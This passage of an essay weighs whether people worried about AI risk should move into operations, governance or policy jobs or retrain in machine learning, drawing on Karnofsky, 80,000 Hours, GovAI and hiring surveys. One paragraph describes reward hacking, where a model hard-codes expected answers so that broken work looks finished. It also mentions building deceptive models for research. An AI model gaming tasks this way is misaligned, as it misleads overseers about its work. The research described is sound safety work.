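# The case for operations, policy and governance roles in AI safety over retraining in machine learning

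## The career choice and Karnofsky's argument from aptitudes

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, whether because a system pursues aims nobody meant to give it or because people use it to do damage. Some of this work is scientific research, but much of it is not, so many people who take the risk seriously face a career choice. A programme manager at a charity or a civil servant in a transport ministry, for example, could spend a year or two learning machine learning, the methods engineers use to train AI systems on data, and then compete for research jobs. Or they could bring the skills they already have to an organisation or government office that works on AI.

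Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure how dangerous they are. Researchers write code, run experiments on models and argue about the results. AI governance is work, including research, on the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how companies build AI and how people use it. Someone in governance might brief a minister or draft the rules under which a company may release a new model. Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running, such as finance, hiring, legal affairs, events and project management. In this debate, a generalist is someone who runs organisations, programmes or projects and does not do research.

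Retraining means spending months or years learning machine learning to compete for technical safety research jobs. It usually starts with an introductory course, often part-time, on how AI systems work and how they might go wrong. Next is a coding bootcamp, with weeks of intensive practice building and training models. It is followed by a research fellowship, a paid programme of a few months in which newcomers carry out a project under an experienced researcher. Some then get a junior post as a researcher or engineer. Strong programmers can skip much of this.

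Neglectedness and replaceability also matter for comparing the options. Neglectedness is how few people or resources a kind of work has compared with what it could use well. Replaceability is how much of a person's contribution someone else would have made anyway in the same job. If a research group picks the best of two hundred applicants and the runner-up is nearly as good, the person hired adds only the small difference between them. If the same group would otherwise have left its finance post empty for a year, the new finance manager adds most of a year's work. The most important kind of work can still have many good applicants, so neither term measures importance.

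### Aptitudes instead of paths

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. In June 2021 he published a post of career advice for longtermists, people who give great weight to how the far future turns out. He compared his approach with that of 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours tended to recommend "paths", or particular roles on particular causes. Karnofsky suggested starting from an aptitude, a kind of work that a person can become good at in many organisations and later apply to several causes.

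His main reason is that people get more useful feedback on their aptitudes than on their career paths. Luck largely decides whether a job is open on a given path, so someone who fails to get one learns little about herself. But she can find out whether she manages people well almost anywhere. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an interview about the post, he imagined two project managers. One is building skills in the hope of a project management job at an effective altruist organisation (effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good). The other has no such plan and wants to know whether she is good at managing projects. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations need no project managers, but a job nobody foresaw, perhaps at an AI company, needs a good one. Karnofsky thinks the second manager was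 asking the right question.

Karnofsky listed nine aptitudes: organisation building, running and boosting; political and bureaucratic work; research on the big questions about the long-term future; communication; entrepreneurship; community building; software engineering; information security; and academia. He did not list technical AI safety research separately. It comes under software engineering, because AI companies employ engineers on safety research, and under academia, because a strong early record in AI can lead to a job as a scientist at a company.

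The programme manager belongs under "organization building, running, and boosting". Karnofsky included a wide range of generally useful skills in this category, such as project management, people management, executive leadership, recruiting, fundraising, events, finance and corporate law. People can learn these skills at almost any organisation that needs them, though he especially liked small, growing ones, where a newcomer can try many things. They can often move between specialisms, but communications, finance and law are the hardest to drift into. His test for being on track is "How generically strong is your performance?" Raises, promotions and reviews count as evidence, but it counts for more if her closest colleagues would give her a glowing reference, provided that they and their organisation are impressive. He also thought that early in a career, doing well matters more than believing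 in the employer's mission, and that the mission deserves more weight once a person's skills have settled.

Operations staff help an organisation reach goals it already has, whereas someone with political and bureaucratic aptitudes rises to an influential position in a government, or a body such as the World Bank, and uses it to change which goals get attention there. Karnofsky advised choosing an institution where one could be reasonably happy for a long time while playing by its rules, asking its senior people how long it takes to rise, and then accepting essentially any job in it. He was wary of starting with graduate school, since a student can spend years there without learning much about the actual work. He judged fit by how quickly and impressively a career advances by the institution's own standards, which people further up can usually assess. He also asked whether the life feels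 sustainable, because advancement in government depends heavily on staying and on meeting written and unwritten expectations.

On which aptitude does the most good, Karnofsky concluded that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them". In his view, an outstanding official and an outstanding engineer both have enormous expected impact, and someone barely keeping their job has less, however important the job seems. He told 80,000 Hours that demand for people rises steeply at every step from okay to good to great to incredible, and that what people can predict about the value of a cause usually does not outweigh how good they will be at the work.

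That is an experienced funder's impression, with no data behind it. A wide spread between good and bad managers also helps a person choose only if she can tell roughly where she would fall in it, which is the purpose of the tests for being on track. An experienced programme manager has years of such evidence about management and none about machine learning, so she should be slow to leave management, and perhaps a short trial of machine learning would teach her a lot. Karnofsky expected most good careers to involve plenty of experiment and changes of course.

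Karnofsky drew a rule of thumb from the claim about variance, which is to minimise *N*, the number of people who are more in demand for an aptitude than you are. Suppose two hundred people would beat our programme manager to a management job and twenty thousand would beat her to an engineering one. The rule would keep her in management. But *N* doesn't reflect the number of vacancies. Two hundred better managers are a serious obstacle if the field has fifty posts for managers, and twenty thousand better engineers matter much less if employers want thirty thousand. The rule therefore needs to be combined with evidence on neglectedness, and the 2021 post contains little. Karnofsky paired the rule with advice to take one's own intuitions seriously, said that his guesses about which aptitude has more impact would be "pretty wild", and closed by discouraging readers from making a radically different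 decision on his say-so.

### Two objections from readers

A commenter called Linch doubted that long preparation is the key to success. Early cryptocurrency traders made fortunes by spotting an opportunity and rearranging their lives around it, and during the pandemic some amateur forecasters and modellers did better than established experts. Linch's impression, from outside the field, was that fairly junior people were also doing much of the most important AI safety work. On this view, capable people can succeed in a new field by dropping everything to enter it, and a decade spent advancing in another career may leave them too absorbed in it to notice the opportunity.

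Karnofsky called this a good point and agreed that cryptocurrency, COVID-19 and the AI safety research of the day all fitted the pattern. He was less sure that it would hold for whatever matters most. He expected many of the best opportunities in the critical period for AI to go to people who had built something up over years: senior figures in AI companies and government, people who can run large projects, people with big audiences or networks, and people with long experience of large AI models or a deep understanding of the risks. He did not think that willingness to drop everything was a skill that needs much practice. He accepted that jumping into a field where people can reach the top unusually quickly could be an excellent move.

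Neither position favours management over machine learning as such. Linch's examples, if anything, support entering research quickly while the field is young, and Karnofsky's list covers experienced engineers as well as senior officials.

Another reader objected, about six months after first reading the post, that it had probably done harm by suggesting that life could go on much as before, with a little more attention to useful skills. This reader thought people should instead start by working out which skills would help the future go well, then learn those, and should be suspicious of advice that leaves them doing roughly what they had already planned. The reader conceded that the safer approach might suit most people, but worried about those who would otherwise have taken bigger risks.

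Karnofsky did not reply to this in the thread, but parts of his post are relevant. He made a real demand of people in unrelated jobs when he asked them to stay ready to switch and warned that a late switch can mean losing pay, status and comfort. Still, a contented programme manager could not learn from his tests for being on track that she is needed for something else, because she passes them by being good at her job.

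### The list of jobs from 2023

Karnofsky came closer to an answer when he started from the world's needs and then asked which jobs would support them. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on his blog Cold Takes on 10 February 2023, he named four things that could reduce the risk: alignment research (work on powerful AI systems that have no unintended aims of their own), standards that dangerous projects must meet, a careful and successful AI company, and strong security.

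Karnofsky put research and engineering on AI safety first. He wrote that these jobs take a lot of talent but not necessarily years of experience or a particular degree. He had seen a number of people switch from other fields, such as physics, and succeed extremely quickly, and he pointed to programmes that help people switch, namely the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, the MLAB bootcamp and the SERI MATS research fellowship. He also thought that engineers were in short supply and that more effort should go into research on making models hard to misuse and on finding out how dangerous AI could become. Researchers could do the latter by, for instance, deliberately building a deceptive model and studying it, much as medical researchers give mice cancer to study the disease.

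Karnofsky made his strongest claim about information security. If a thief or a foreign state can copy a powerful AI system, nearly every other risk gets worse. He found it plausible that security was as important as alignment at that moment, in terms of how much one more good person would help. He also called it an easier path, because a newcomer can learn from a large profession outside AI. Few of that profession's members worked on AI, and companies struggled to hire them. This option fits poorly into a debate about whether to learn machine learning, since it may well require retraining in a different subject.

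The remaining entries ask for less technical skill:

- Other roles at AI companies. Many need no technical background, but they may speed up dangerous technology, so the choice depends on what one thinks of the company.
- Government and the think tanks that advise it. These are open to people without specialist training and probably take a long time to pay off. He especially valued knowledge of AI in countries that outsiders find hard to understand.
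- Politics, including campaigns and polling, for those with a clear view of which politicians to help.
- Forecasting, for people with a strong record of predictions. They can build it part-time.
- "Meta" careers, which help other people learn about the issues and find useful jobs.
- Projects with little guidance, such as developing safety standards or educating board members. He recommended these only to readers who recognised themselves at once.

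Karnofsky's list has no separate entry for operations. An operations manager could fit under "other roles at AI companies" or "meta" careers, but Karnofsky did not say that managers were scarcer than researchers, and he did not advise anyone against retraining. He thought it was bad to rush into a mediocre fit with any of the jobs he listed, and better to build skills outside AI while waiting for a great fit. He also warned that most of these jobs call for independent judgement about AI risk, so a manager who brings only a narrow skill and waits for instructions may do badly.

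### Later statements, 2024 and 2025

In 2021 Karnofsky ended a series of essays on AI without telling readers what to do. He explained in *Call to Vigilance* that too many questions remained open about which actions help and which do harm. By 18 January 2024 he saw the situation changing. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that well-developed organisations now had demanding jobs with fairly clear goals, many of which suited people who knew little about AI.

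Karnofsky named the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body; three fellowship routes into US policy, run by AAAS, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress; the companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic; and METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. Many of the jobs served a plan in which teams would develop tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a bioweapon, and a bad result would oblige the developer to add protections or stop. Software engineering looked especially valuable to him, and experience with AI was not essential. He was more tentative about generalists, writing that these organisations "might have openings" for them, with project management and research as useful backgrounds. He looked mainly for organisations with at least ten open roles on 80,000 Hours' job board, which would exclude a small non-profit looking for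 its first operations manager, so the list cannot show how scarce such people were.

The change of view is sharpest in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview conducted in July 2025 and published that October. Karnofsky said that for years, working on AI safety had meant theorising or trying to persuade people, with little sign of whether any of it worked. Now there was plenty of "well-scoped object-level work", in which a person joins an organisation, gets a manager and a defined problem, and can tell whether she has solved it.

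One of his examples concerns reward hacking, where a model cheats to make a task look finished, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program that doesn't really work. Developers can tell the model during training that such tricks are fine, and tell it in real use that they are not. This is meant to keep training from teaching the model to defy what people want. Karnofsky said this apparently works to some degree, and researchers can measure how often the model still cheats. He had once expected little from alignment research, but now he wanted to "shovel people into it".

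His other examples range well beyond machine learning. He wanted people to work out when it is acceptable to lie to an AI system, to track how many users say they are in love with one, to stockpile protective masks against pandemics, and to decide how a model should weigh a user's wishes against the user's long-term interests. He praised Anthropic's lawyers and said there were many ordinary jobs running AI organisations and their business side. But he thought slightly too much effort was going into policy, especially US federal policy, because people treated it as the default for anyone not doing alignment research at a time when Washington was not very receptive. He called this a marginal point and said the political climate might change.

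Karnofsky's advice on how to choose had barely changed since 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that he would gather several options that could plausibly be the best and then choose by personal fit, because estimates of impact are mostly noise beyond a certain point. For the programme manager, this means management and machine learning both remain options until she has some evidence of how well she would do at each.

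By then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, advising it on how to prepare for the risks of advanced AI. His wife is its president and a co-founder, and his interviewer put the family's stake at tens, conceivably hundreds, of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate and said that people should not simply trust him. He had also disclosed the connection in the 2023 and 2024 posts. These ties are a reason to discount his case for joining an AI company, Anthropic in particular. They weigh less against his rule about fit, because that rule would lead a good civil servant back to the civil service as readily as to an AI company.

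## The claim that operations and management staff are the scarcest

Karnofsky's advice about fit leaves open which roles employers struggle to fill. In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026) argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that generalists had become harder to hire than researchers. They used "generalists" to mean programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff, founders and people who do field-building, which means recruiting, training, connecting and funding people so that a field grows. They wrote on behalf of two organisations that train newcomers. Kairos is a non-profit that supports university AI safety groups and runs SPAR, a large research training programme, and Constellation runs a shared workplace for people in the field. They drew on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about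 30 senior leaders.

### The argument from April 2026

The first premise is about training. Topaz and colleagues estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programmes for other work would train about 300. Those seven cover journalism, entrepreneurship, policy careers in the United States and the European Union, communications, and running university groups, but none is aimed at operations managers. Most of the students who run university groups still intend to become researchers. Topaz and colleagues also estimated that only five to ten field-building generalists a year find jobs through the existing routes.

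The research total probably counts some people more than once, because Topaz and colleagues included both SPAR and MATS and described a typical researcher moving from the first to the second. The comparison is also a weaker guide to the supply of managers than to the supply of researchers. A manager can learn the job in a hospital or a software company, as Karnofsky said of organisation-building in general, but hardly anyone learns AI safety research that way. The lack of fellowships for managers therefore doesn't show that managers are scarce.

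Most of the argument rests on the second premise, which is about hiring. Topaz and colleagues reported that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements of strong commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. They didn't name the employers because they hadn't asked permission to disclose the results of recent hiring rounds. The non-research jobs they had in mind require more knowledge of the field than an introductory course gives, so the comparison would exclude a vacancy for an accountant.

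Their third premise is that each extra researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top tenth of research talent. They think there are more good technical and policy ideas than the field has the capacity to get governments and companies to act on. They also expected AI safety to receive much more money within two or three years and to have too few people to spend it well. They offered no measurements to support this premise. The premise is also no reason for a programme manager to stay in her role if she would be among the top tenth of researchers.

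Topaz and colleagues claimed that one more good generalist would help the field turn more of its money and ideas into working projects than one more good researcher would. They did not claim that generalists matter more than researchers. The same post advertised the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists, so they had something to gain from being believed. But Kairos already ran a very large programme for researchers and could have kept saying that the field lacked researchers.

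### Hard and soft operations

Topaz and colleagues distinguished two kinds of operations work to explain why a role can be hard to fill even when hundreds of people apply. Hard operations, such as finance, law and human resources, require professional expertise, and an experienced professional from outside the field will usually do. Soft operations, such as running programmes and managing talent, require someone who understands AI safety well enough to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss. A finance manager can close the accounts of an AI safety charity much as she would those of a museum, but the person who runs its fellowship has to judge which applicants and mentors are worth backing.

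Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, made the same distinction and added that almost every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field, while larger organisations have many that don't. Zurek gathered all the posts and documents on hiring and training found in a search covering roughly three years, along with informal conversations and five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. The review is the broadest survey of the question, but Zurek had been around AI safety for only four months and warned that much of the material comes from a handful of prolific writers. The review also uses the same figure of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows, so its agreement with the April argument is only partly independent.

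The review makes the best case for a senior operations hire. Suppose a research group of eight has the money for four more people. Someone has to run the hiring round, write the contracts, sort out visas and payroll, and see that the newcomers have what they need. If the lead researchers do all this, their research suffers, and they may stop after one hire. If they first hire a good head of operations, she takes over this work and the group fills the other three positions. She then deserves credit for much of what those three produce.

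This works only where administration limits the group's growth, and often something else does. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mostly about technical work, and heard that the main obstacle was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. A head of operations can free some of a senior researcher's time but can't judge whether a junior's experiment was worth running.

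### Research managers, leaders and grantmakers

Research managers might ease that problem. They keep projects on course and help researchers develop, and they came first in 80,000 Hours' January 2026 list, *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*. According to 80,000 Hours, the job requires some familiarity with AI safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience, but often doesn't require great research ability. Project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do it well. The job remains hard to fill partly because people who care about AI safety tend to want to do the research themselves.

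The list also included executives, founders, field-builders, communicators, mid-career professionals and support staff. 80,000 Hours thought someone who had managed and grown a team of more than 30 could make a big difference at a leading organisation without much direct experience of AI. The list grew out of a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, though 80,000 Hours said other leaders were telling it similar things. Kidd is also one of the writers Zurek relied on most, and he gave guidance on the 23 interviews, so a good deal of the evidence comes from a few well-placed people.

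The evidence on leaders and founders is weaker. Zurek had heard of a few organisations that struggled for a long time to find a leader, but found no systematic data. A shortage of leaders would be hard to see from outside, because a researcher may fill the vacancy out of duty. Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

Grantmakers decide which projects a foundation funds. Zurek cited an estimate from Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety and that they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In the 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. But a profession this small can be badly short of people and still have only a few dozen openings. 80,000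 Hours has treated grantmaking as a job to take after becoming an expert in a field, though Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school.

### What employers told two job-seekers

Also in 2026, two experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety asked about 20 organisations in the field how they hire generalists. Twelve replied. The first write-up is based on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response, mostly from field-building and governance groups. The two acknowledged that their own job searches inclined them to see a gap, and that they had started out hoping to create a fellowship to fill it.

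Nearly all interviewees said that people were usually hired through referrals, such as a recommendation from a former colleague or a conference acquaintance. Open hiring rounds brought few applicants or unsuitable ones. A participant who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the roles handled in a year were close to operations. By contrast, a leader at a small, established research organisation said that hiring was not among its main problems, since a referral had filled its last difficult operations post. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation with good contacts can fill a vacancy quickly while capable people outside its network may never hear of the job.

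The interviewees had enough motivated juniors but wanted senior people with years of experience making judgements, who know how businesses and government offices run and can talk to people outside the movement. This is in tension with the April argument, which proposed training ambitious young people for generalist jobs and held that they can learn quickly. In Zurek's account, which falls between the two, employers want both experience and commitment but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who lack commitment.

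Several interviewees thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs within weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. They disagreed about research managers. One thought a background close to research was essential and that a strong project manager would struggle without it. Another thought a manager could learn enough in weeks and that seniority mattered more. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted that weeks could be enough without a great deal of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who say otherwise have low standards.

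The answer determines how far we can rely on the idea of soft operations. If an able manager needs only a month or two to learn the field, employers could hire and train her, and they are partly responsible for the shortage. The interviews include one supporting case, in which a senior professional with no AI safety experience took a job dealing with outside institutions, learned the context in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. But an outsider who has learned the vocabulary may still not know which of two promising projects to fund, and her employer could take a long time to notice.

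### A shortage of people or a high bar

The same pair then held 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. Thirteen of the professionals, who averaged 15 years in areas such as technology, law, policy and operations, said that trying to enter the field was the most complicated career move they had made. One went through eight hiring stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. For seven of the professionals, continuing to try no longer seemed sustainable. Most of the job-seekers came forward after reading the first write-up, so people who had entered the field easily are probably underrepresented.

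One employer received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. A hiring manager reported routinely finding at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. That is hard to reconcile with zero to five qualified applicants unless most of the 20 failed the later tests of commitment and knowledge. Some probably did, and others may have been weaker than their CVs suggested. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Recruiters also complained of CVs, apparently written with AI, that matched the advertisement too closely to be believable.

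But some of the filters look only loosely related to the work. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes she had completed and whether she used the right words. A civil servant who has worried about AI for years could fail such a test. Several job-seekers also described employers that would rather leave a post empty for months than risk a bad hire. That caution may be right for a team of ten, where one poor manager can do a lot of damage, but the delay is a drawback for anyone who thinks there is little time left.

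Data from the wider economy help to rule out one explanation, a general lack of people who can manage AI projects. In April 2021, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an analysis of the American AI workforce by Diana Gehlhaus and Ilya Rahkovsky. They used census records, job advertisements and other data to study 54 technical and non-technical occupations, mainly from 2015 to 2019. They found that demand for computer research scientists probably exceeded supply, since employment and pay had risen strongly, but they found no notable gap for project management specialists. Their figures are for one country, predate ChatGPT, and cover ordinary firms, which don't consider a project manager's views on human extinction when hiring. The figures suggest that any shortage in AI safety is of managers who also have the knowledge and commitment its employers want.

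Employers who can't find people usually offer more, so pay is also evidence of scarcity. In autumn 2025 Kairos advertised for a founding generalist at $90,000 to $150,000 and offered $5,000 to whoever referred the successful candidate. In 2026 its generalist posts had a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Apart from the location allowance, the bottom of the range had risen and the top had fallen slightly, but the jobs were not identical and one employer proves little. Still, Zurek observed that technical posts typically pay better, which one would not expect if generalists were the hardest people to hire. Charities do have other reasons to hold pay down, including what donors will accept.

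This suggests a high hiring bar more than a lack of capable people. The programme manager would be hard to replace if she met that bar, but otherwise the vacancy wouldn't help her and she would be one more name among the 670. Learning the field and getting to know people who work in it could improve her chances more than another certificate in project management.

### Counting the people already there

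Topaz and colleagues put the number of people in non-research roles at a few hundred, against a few thousand researchers. The closest thing to an independent check is a September 2025 count that lists AI safety organisations and estimates their full-time staff. It puts roughly 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures appear to contradict those from April, since they put the whole field at about 1,100 people, split almost evenly.

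However, the two counts measure different things. The 2025 count sorts people by employer, so an office manager at a technical laboratory counts as technical, and a researcher at a think tank counts as non-technical. Its "non-technical" category covers governance, policy and advocacy organisations, and the count does not list operations staff separately. Readers pointed out that it omits many academics and Chinese groups, and it also includes some staff of broad institutes who work on other subjects. A wider definition of the field could plausibly include a few thousand researchers, but nobody has published a headcount by role that would confirm the ratio.

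The ratio would also be weak evidence of a shortage, since a hospital with ten nurses for every administrator may still have too many administrators. Better evidence would be how many posts of each kind are open, how long they stay open, and what happens to the work in the meantime.

### The operations shortage of 2018

Todd and Duda (2018) made a similar claim about effective altruism in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, published by 80,000 Hours in March 2018. They argued that operations was among the highest-impact work in the movement and in the effort to prevent human extinction, partly on the basis of a 2017 survey that asked leaders which skills they most needed. The article's current version, *Operations management*, still includes the results. Across their answers about their own organisation and the wider movement, leaders named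 operations 23 times, as often as machine learning expertise. They named management and generalist research 33 times each, and government and policy expertise 29 times.

80,000 Hours also responded to the objection that operations staff are easy to replace. It had asked leaders what recent hires were worth to them, allowing for the chance of hiring someone else. The median answer, in donations over three years, was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. Those figures covered all kinds of work, including operations, research and outreach, so they did not isolate the value of operations hires. 80,000 Hours therefore asked two managers who hired operations staff, and both gave high figures. It added that taking a replaceable job frees the runner-up to do good elsewhere. It also thought outsiders seldom did well in operations roles except in areas such as accounting and law.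 People drew a similar line between hard and soft operations eight years later.

Readers responded, and within about two years the shortage had eased. In a note added to the article, 80,000 Hours reported that more people in the movement had become interested in operations, that outsiders seemed easier to hire, and that the remaining openings had grown more competitive. Funding then surged in 2021 and 2022, and 80,000 Hours wrote that organisations again needed more operations staff to expand.

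Even then, employers disagreed. In reply to a question on the movement's online forum about whether the shortage was back, someone who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy said that requests to recommend operations candidates had outnumbered those for any other role over the previous year. Another person, who had hired for two fully remote organisations, had never noticed a shortage, even in 2018, and now regularly got more than 100 applications and about ten highly skilled candidates per round. He suspected that location explained the difference, because employers who insisted on San Francisco or London were offering modest pay in very expensive cities. After reading the other replies, he accepted that many groups were struggling.

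The shortage announced in April 2026 may fade in the same way. Later that year, Kairos (2026) reported a major shift of field-building effort towards generalists. MATS had decided to open a track for founders and field-builders, other new programmes had started, and many people were moving from research into generalist work. Demand was also rising. Kairos had grown from three staff in January to 12, had $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend over two years, and was advertising ten roles, nearly all for people who run programmes or teams. Anyone planning to spend a year preparing for such a job may want to check how many are still open before starting and again halfway through.

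## The claim that policy and governance lack people

The claim that AI governance is short of people is older than the claim about generalists. It is most closely associated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation that also runs fellowships. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

### Why GovAI trains people

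Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, started from the people who will make the decisions that matter, such as chief executives, generals and heads of state. Research is useful if it gives them something to draw on when they decide. In what Dafoe called the product model, research provides a written answer to a specific question, much as vaccine research produces a vaccine. He thought perhaps 80% of the value lay outside the written answer. In what he called the field-building model, researchers learn the subject as they work and gain the standing to be listened to, and their employers find out which juniors are good, train them and help them into jobs.

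Dafoe's example was international control of AI. He predicted that any plan drafted many years ahead would almost certainly fail, because too much depends on details nobody can know yet. The attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946 depended on bargaining between the United States and the Soviet Union, on technical facts about making bombs, and on the quirks of a few officials. According to Dafoe, the most serious plan needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe therefore wanted experts who already had the trust of people in power and could adapt their knowledge to the situation.

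The number and kind of such experts needed depend on where one thinks the danger lies. Dafoe thought that if one AI system might soon improve itself and overpower everyone, the priority was technical safety and the few groups likely to build such a system. If AI is more like steam power or electricity, the harm could come through arms races, surveillance or mass unemployment, and the field needs people who understand nuclear deterrence, competition policy or labour markets. Dafoe took both views seriously and wanted a broad range of expertise.

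The 80% figure is a guess, and Dafoe was running an organisation that trained people. He also argues that having more experts would be valuable, which doesn't establish whether too few people want to become experts.

In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its current director, Ben Garfinkel, still describes expertise and staffing inside key institutions, especially government bodies, as normally "uncomfortably scarce". But GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and hosted 81 fellows for three months each (Garfinkel's note gives 74). That is more than 200 applications per place, although the same person may have applied more than once. About 60% of former fellows are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or different fields, including other parts of AI safety. Some of them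 presumably preferred to study, but if the field were desperate for newly trained people, employers would probably have hired more of such a select group.

GovAI also reported rising demand for people who don't do research, and in 2026 it opened a fellowship track for them. Its advertisement for the *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* listed operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the people most in demand. Fellows received £12,000 for three months in London, and earlier projects of this kind included running an event and planning communications for a new AI safety organisation. The programme manager is much closer to these jobs than to Dafoe's experts. GovAI has filled some of these jobs itself. Its report named eleven new operations staff, including a general counsel, after a year in which its full-time staff grew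 from about 30 to 40.

### What governance employers want

The fullest public account of governance hiring comes from interviews in 2023 with a small number of people who hired for research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them were interested in people for policy development, the work of drawing up concrete proposals for what a government or an AI company should do. Opportunities to get useful policies adopted had become more frequent, but few people could do the work because it requires both judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and knowing who inside the institution would have to do what to carry it out. Someone can argue well that governments should slow the spread of dangerous models without knowing which agency could do it or under what law.

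Think tanks looked for people who could write a decision memo quickly when a political opening appeared. Some AI companies wanted staff to build agreement inside the company so that it would carry out its own policies. The interviewer warned that employers were describing the kinds of people they would look for next, and that they might not have had vacancies at the time.

Employers thought juniors tended to know too few facts, for example about how institutions really decide things, how developers train AI systems, or how governments had regulated cybersecurity. Weak writing held some back, and others struggled to break a complex question into parts. Juniors also spent too much effort learning who in AI governance was working on what, which employers considered easy to pick up. Job-seekers described almost the reverse in operations hiring, where familiarity with the community seemed to work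 as a filter.

The 2023 picture is now three years old, and later evidence supports only part of it. MATS Research interviewed some governance employers in late 2025, though fewer than technical ones. These employers said the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what powers regulators have. Employers said people learn much of this only by working in government, and they considered a placement in a congressional office or an agency far more useful than a policy project done in isolation. They also thought successful candidates could work with people they disagreed with and accept partial wins.

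So the complaint that candidates don't understand institutions has held up, but there has been no comparable follow-up on the specific demand for policy development. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek saw unpublished data that suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. But she found "close to zero" public information about current hiring needs in governance organisations, and was least sure of this part of her review.

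Zurek estimated that 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance work and that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year, compared with more than 2,000 from research fellowships. Most of the governance programmes had plenty of applications, but at least a few took fewer people than they had room for. This might mean that too few applicants met the basic requirements or, as with generalists, that the bar is too high.

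The civil servant in the transport ministry looks fairly well placed on this evidence. She already has the knowledge of government that employers find hardest to teach. She mainly needs to learn about AI, and she may be able to do that without leaving her job. GovAI's Policy Program, for instance, is remote, part-time and twelve weeks long, although only 16 people completed it in 2025.

### Governance work that needs machine learning

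Some governance jobs do require people who can build and test models. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do. They found that many rules assumed tools that were missing or unreliable. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. At the time, nobody had a method for verifying from outside whether a company was training a large model.

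Reuel and colleagues argued that governments need technical staff to set priorities, turn them into precise requirements and enforce those requirements. As a warning, they cited the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose engineers did not fully understand flight software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software ended up in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny, though limited resources and industry pressure also contributed to the failure.

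Governments struggle to hire technical staff. According to 2017 figures cited by Reuel and colleagues, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65% joined companies. Governments pay much less than companies, and academics who take on policy work may wait longer for tenure. The figures are old, and we can't tell from them how many posts governments had to offer. Reuel and colleagues also noted that there was little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments were.

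Their examples help separate jobs that need machine learning from those that don't. Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities, audits a developer, advises a court on technical evidence or decides how to sort AI systems by risk needs expertise in it. Someone who drafts a bill, runs a register of developers or briefs a minister needs to know roughly how these systems work and how far to trust a test result, and can ask a specialist about the rest.

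Some technical questions fall between the two, and nobody has yet defined them precisely. One from the 2023 interviews was how well companies will be able to train a model across many separate sites. An employer can't easily hand this to a contractor, because working out exactly what to ask is part of the job. The interviewer's contacts thought people who could do this were especially scarce, since it takes both technical skill and a sense of strategy.

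A trained machine learning researcher might therefore add more in a ministry than in another laboratory. This reasoning applies less to someone who would have to learn the subject from scratch. A bootcamp would make her a better-informed official but probably wouldn't qualify her to audit a frontier model, and a shorter course might teach her enough to draft rules.

### Location, citizenship and slow careers

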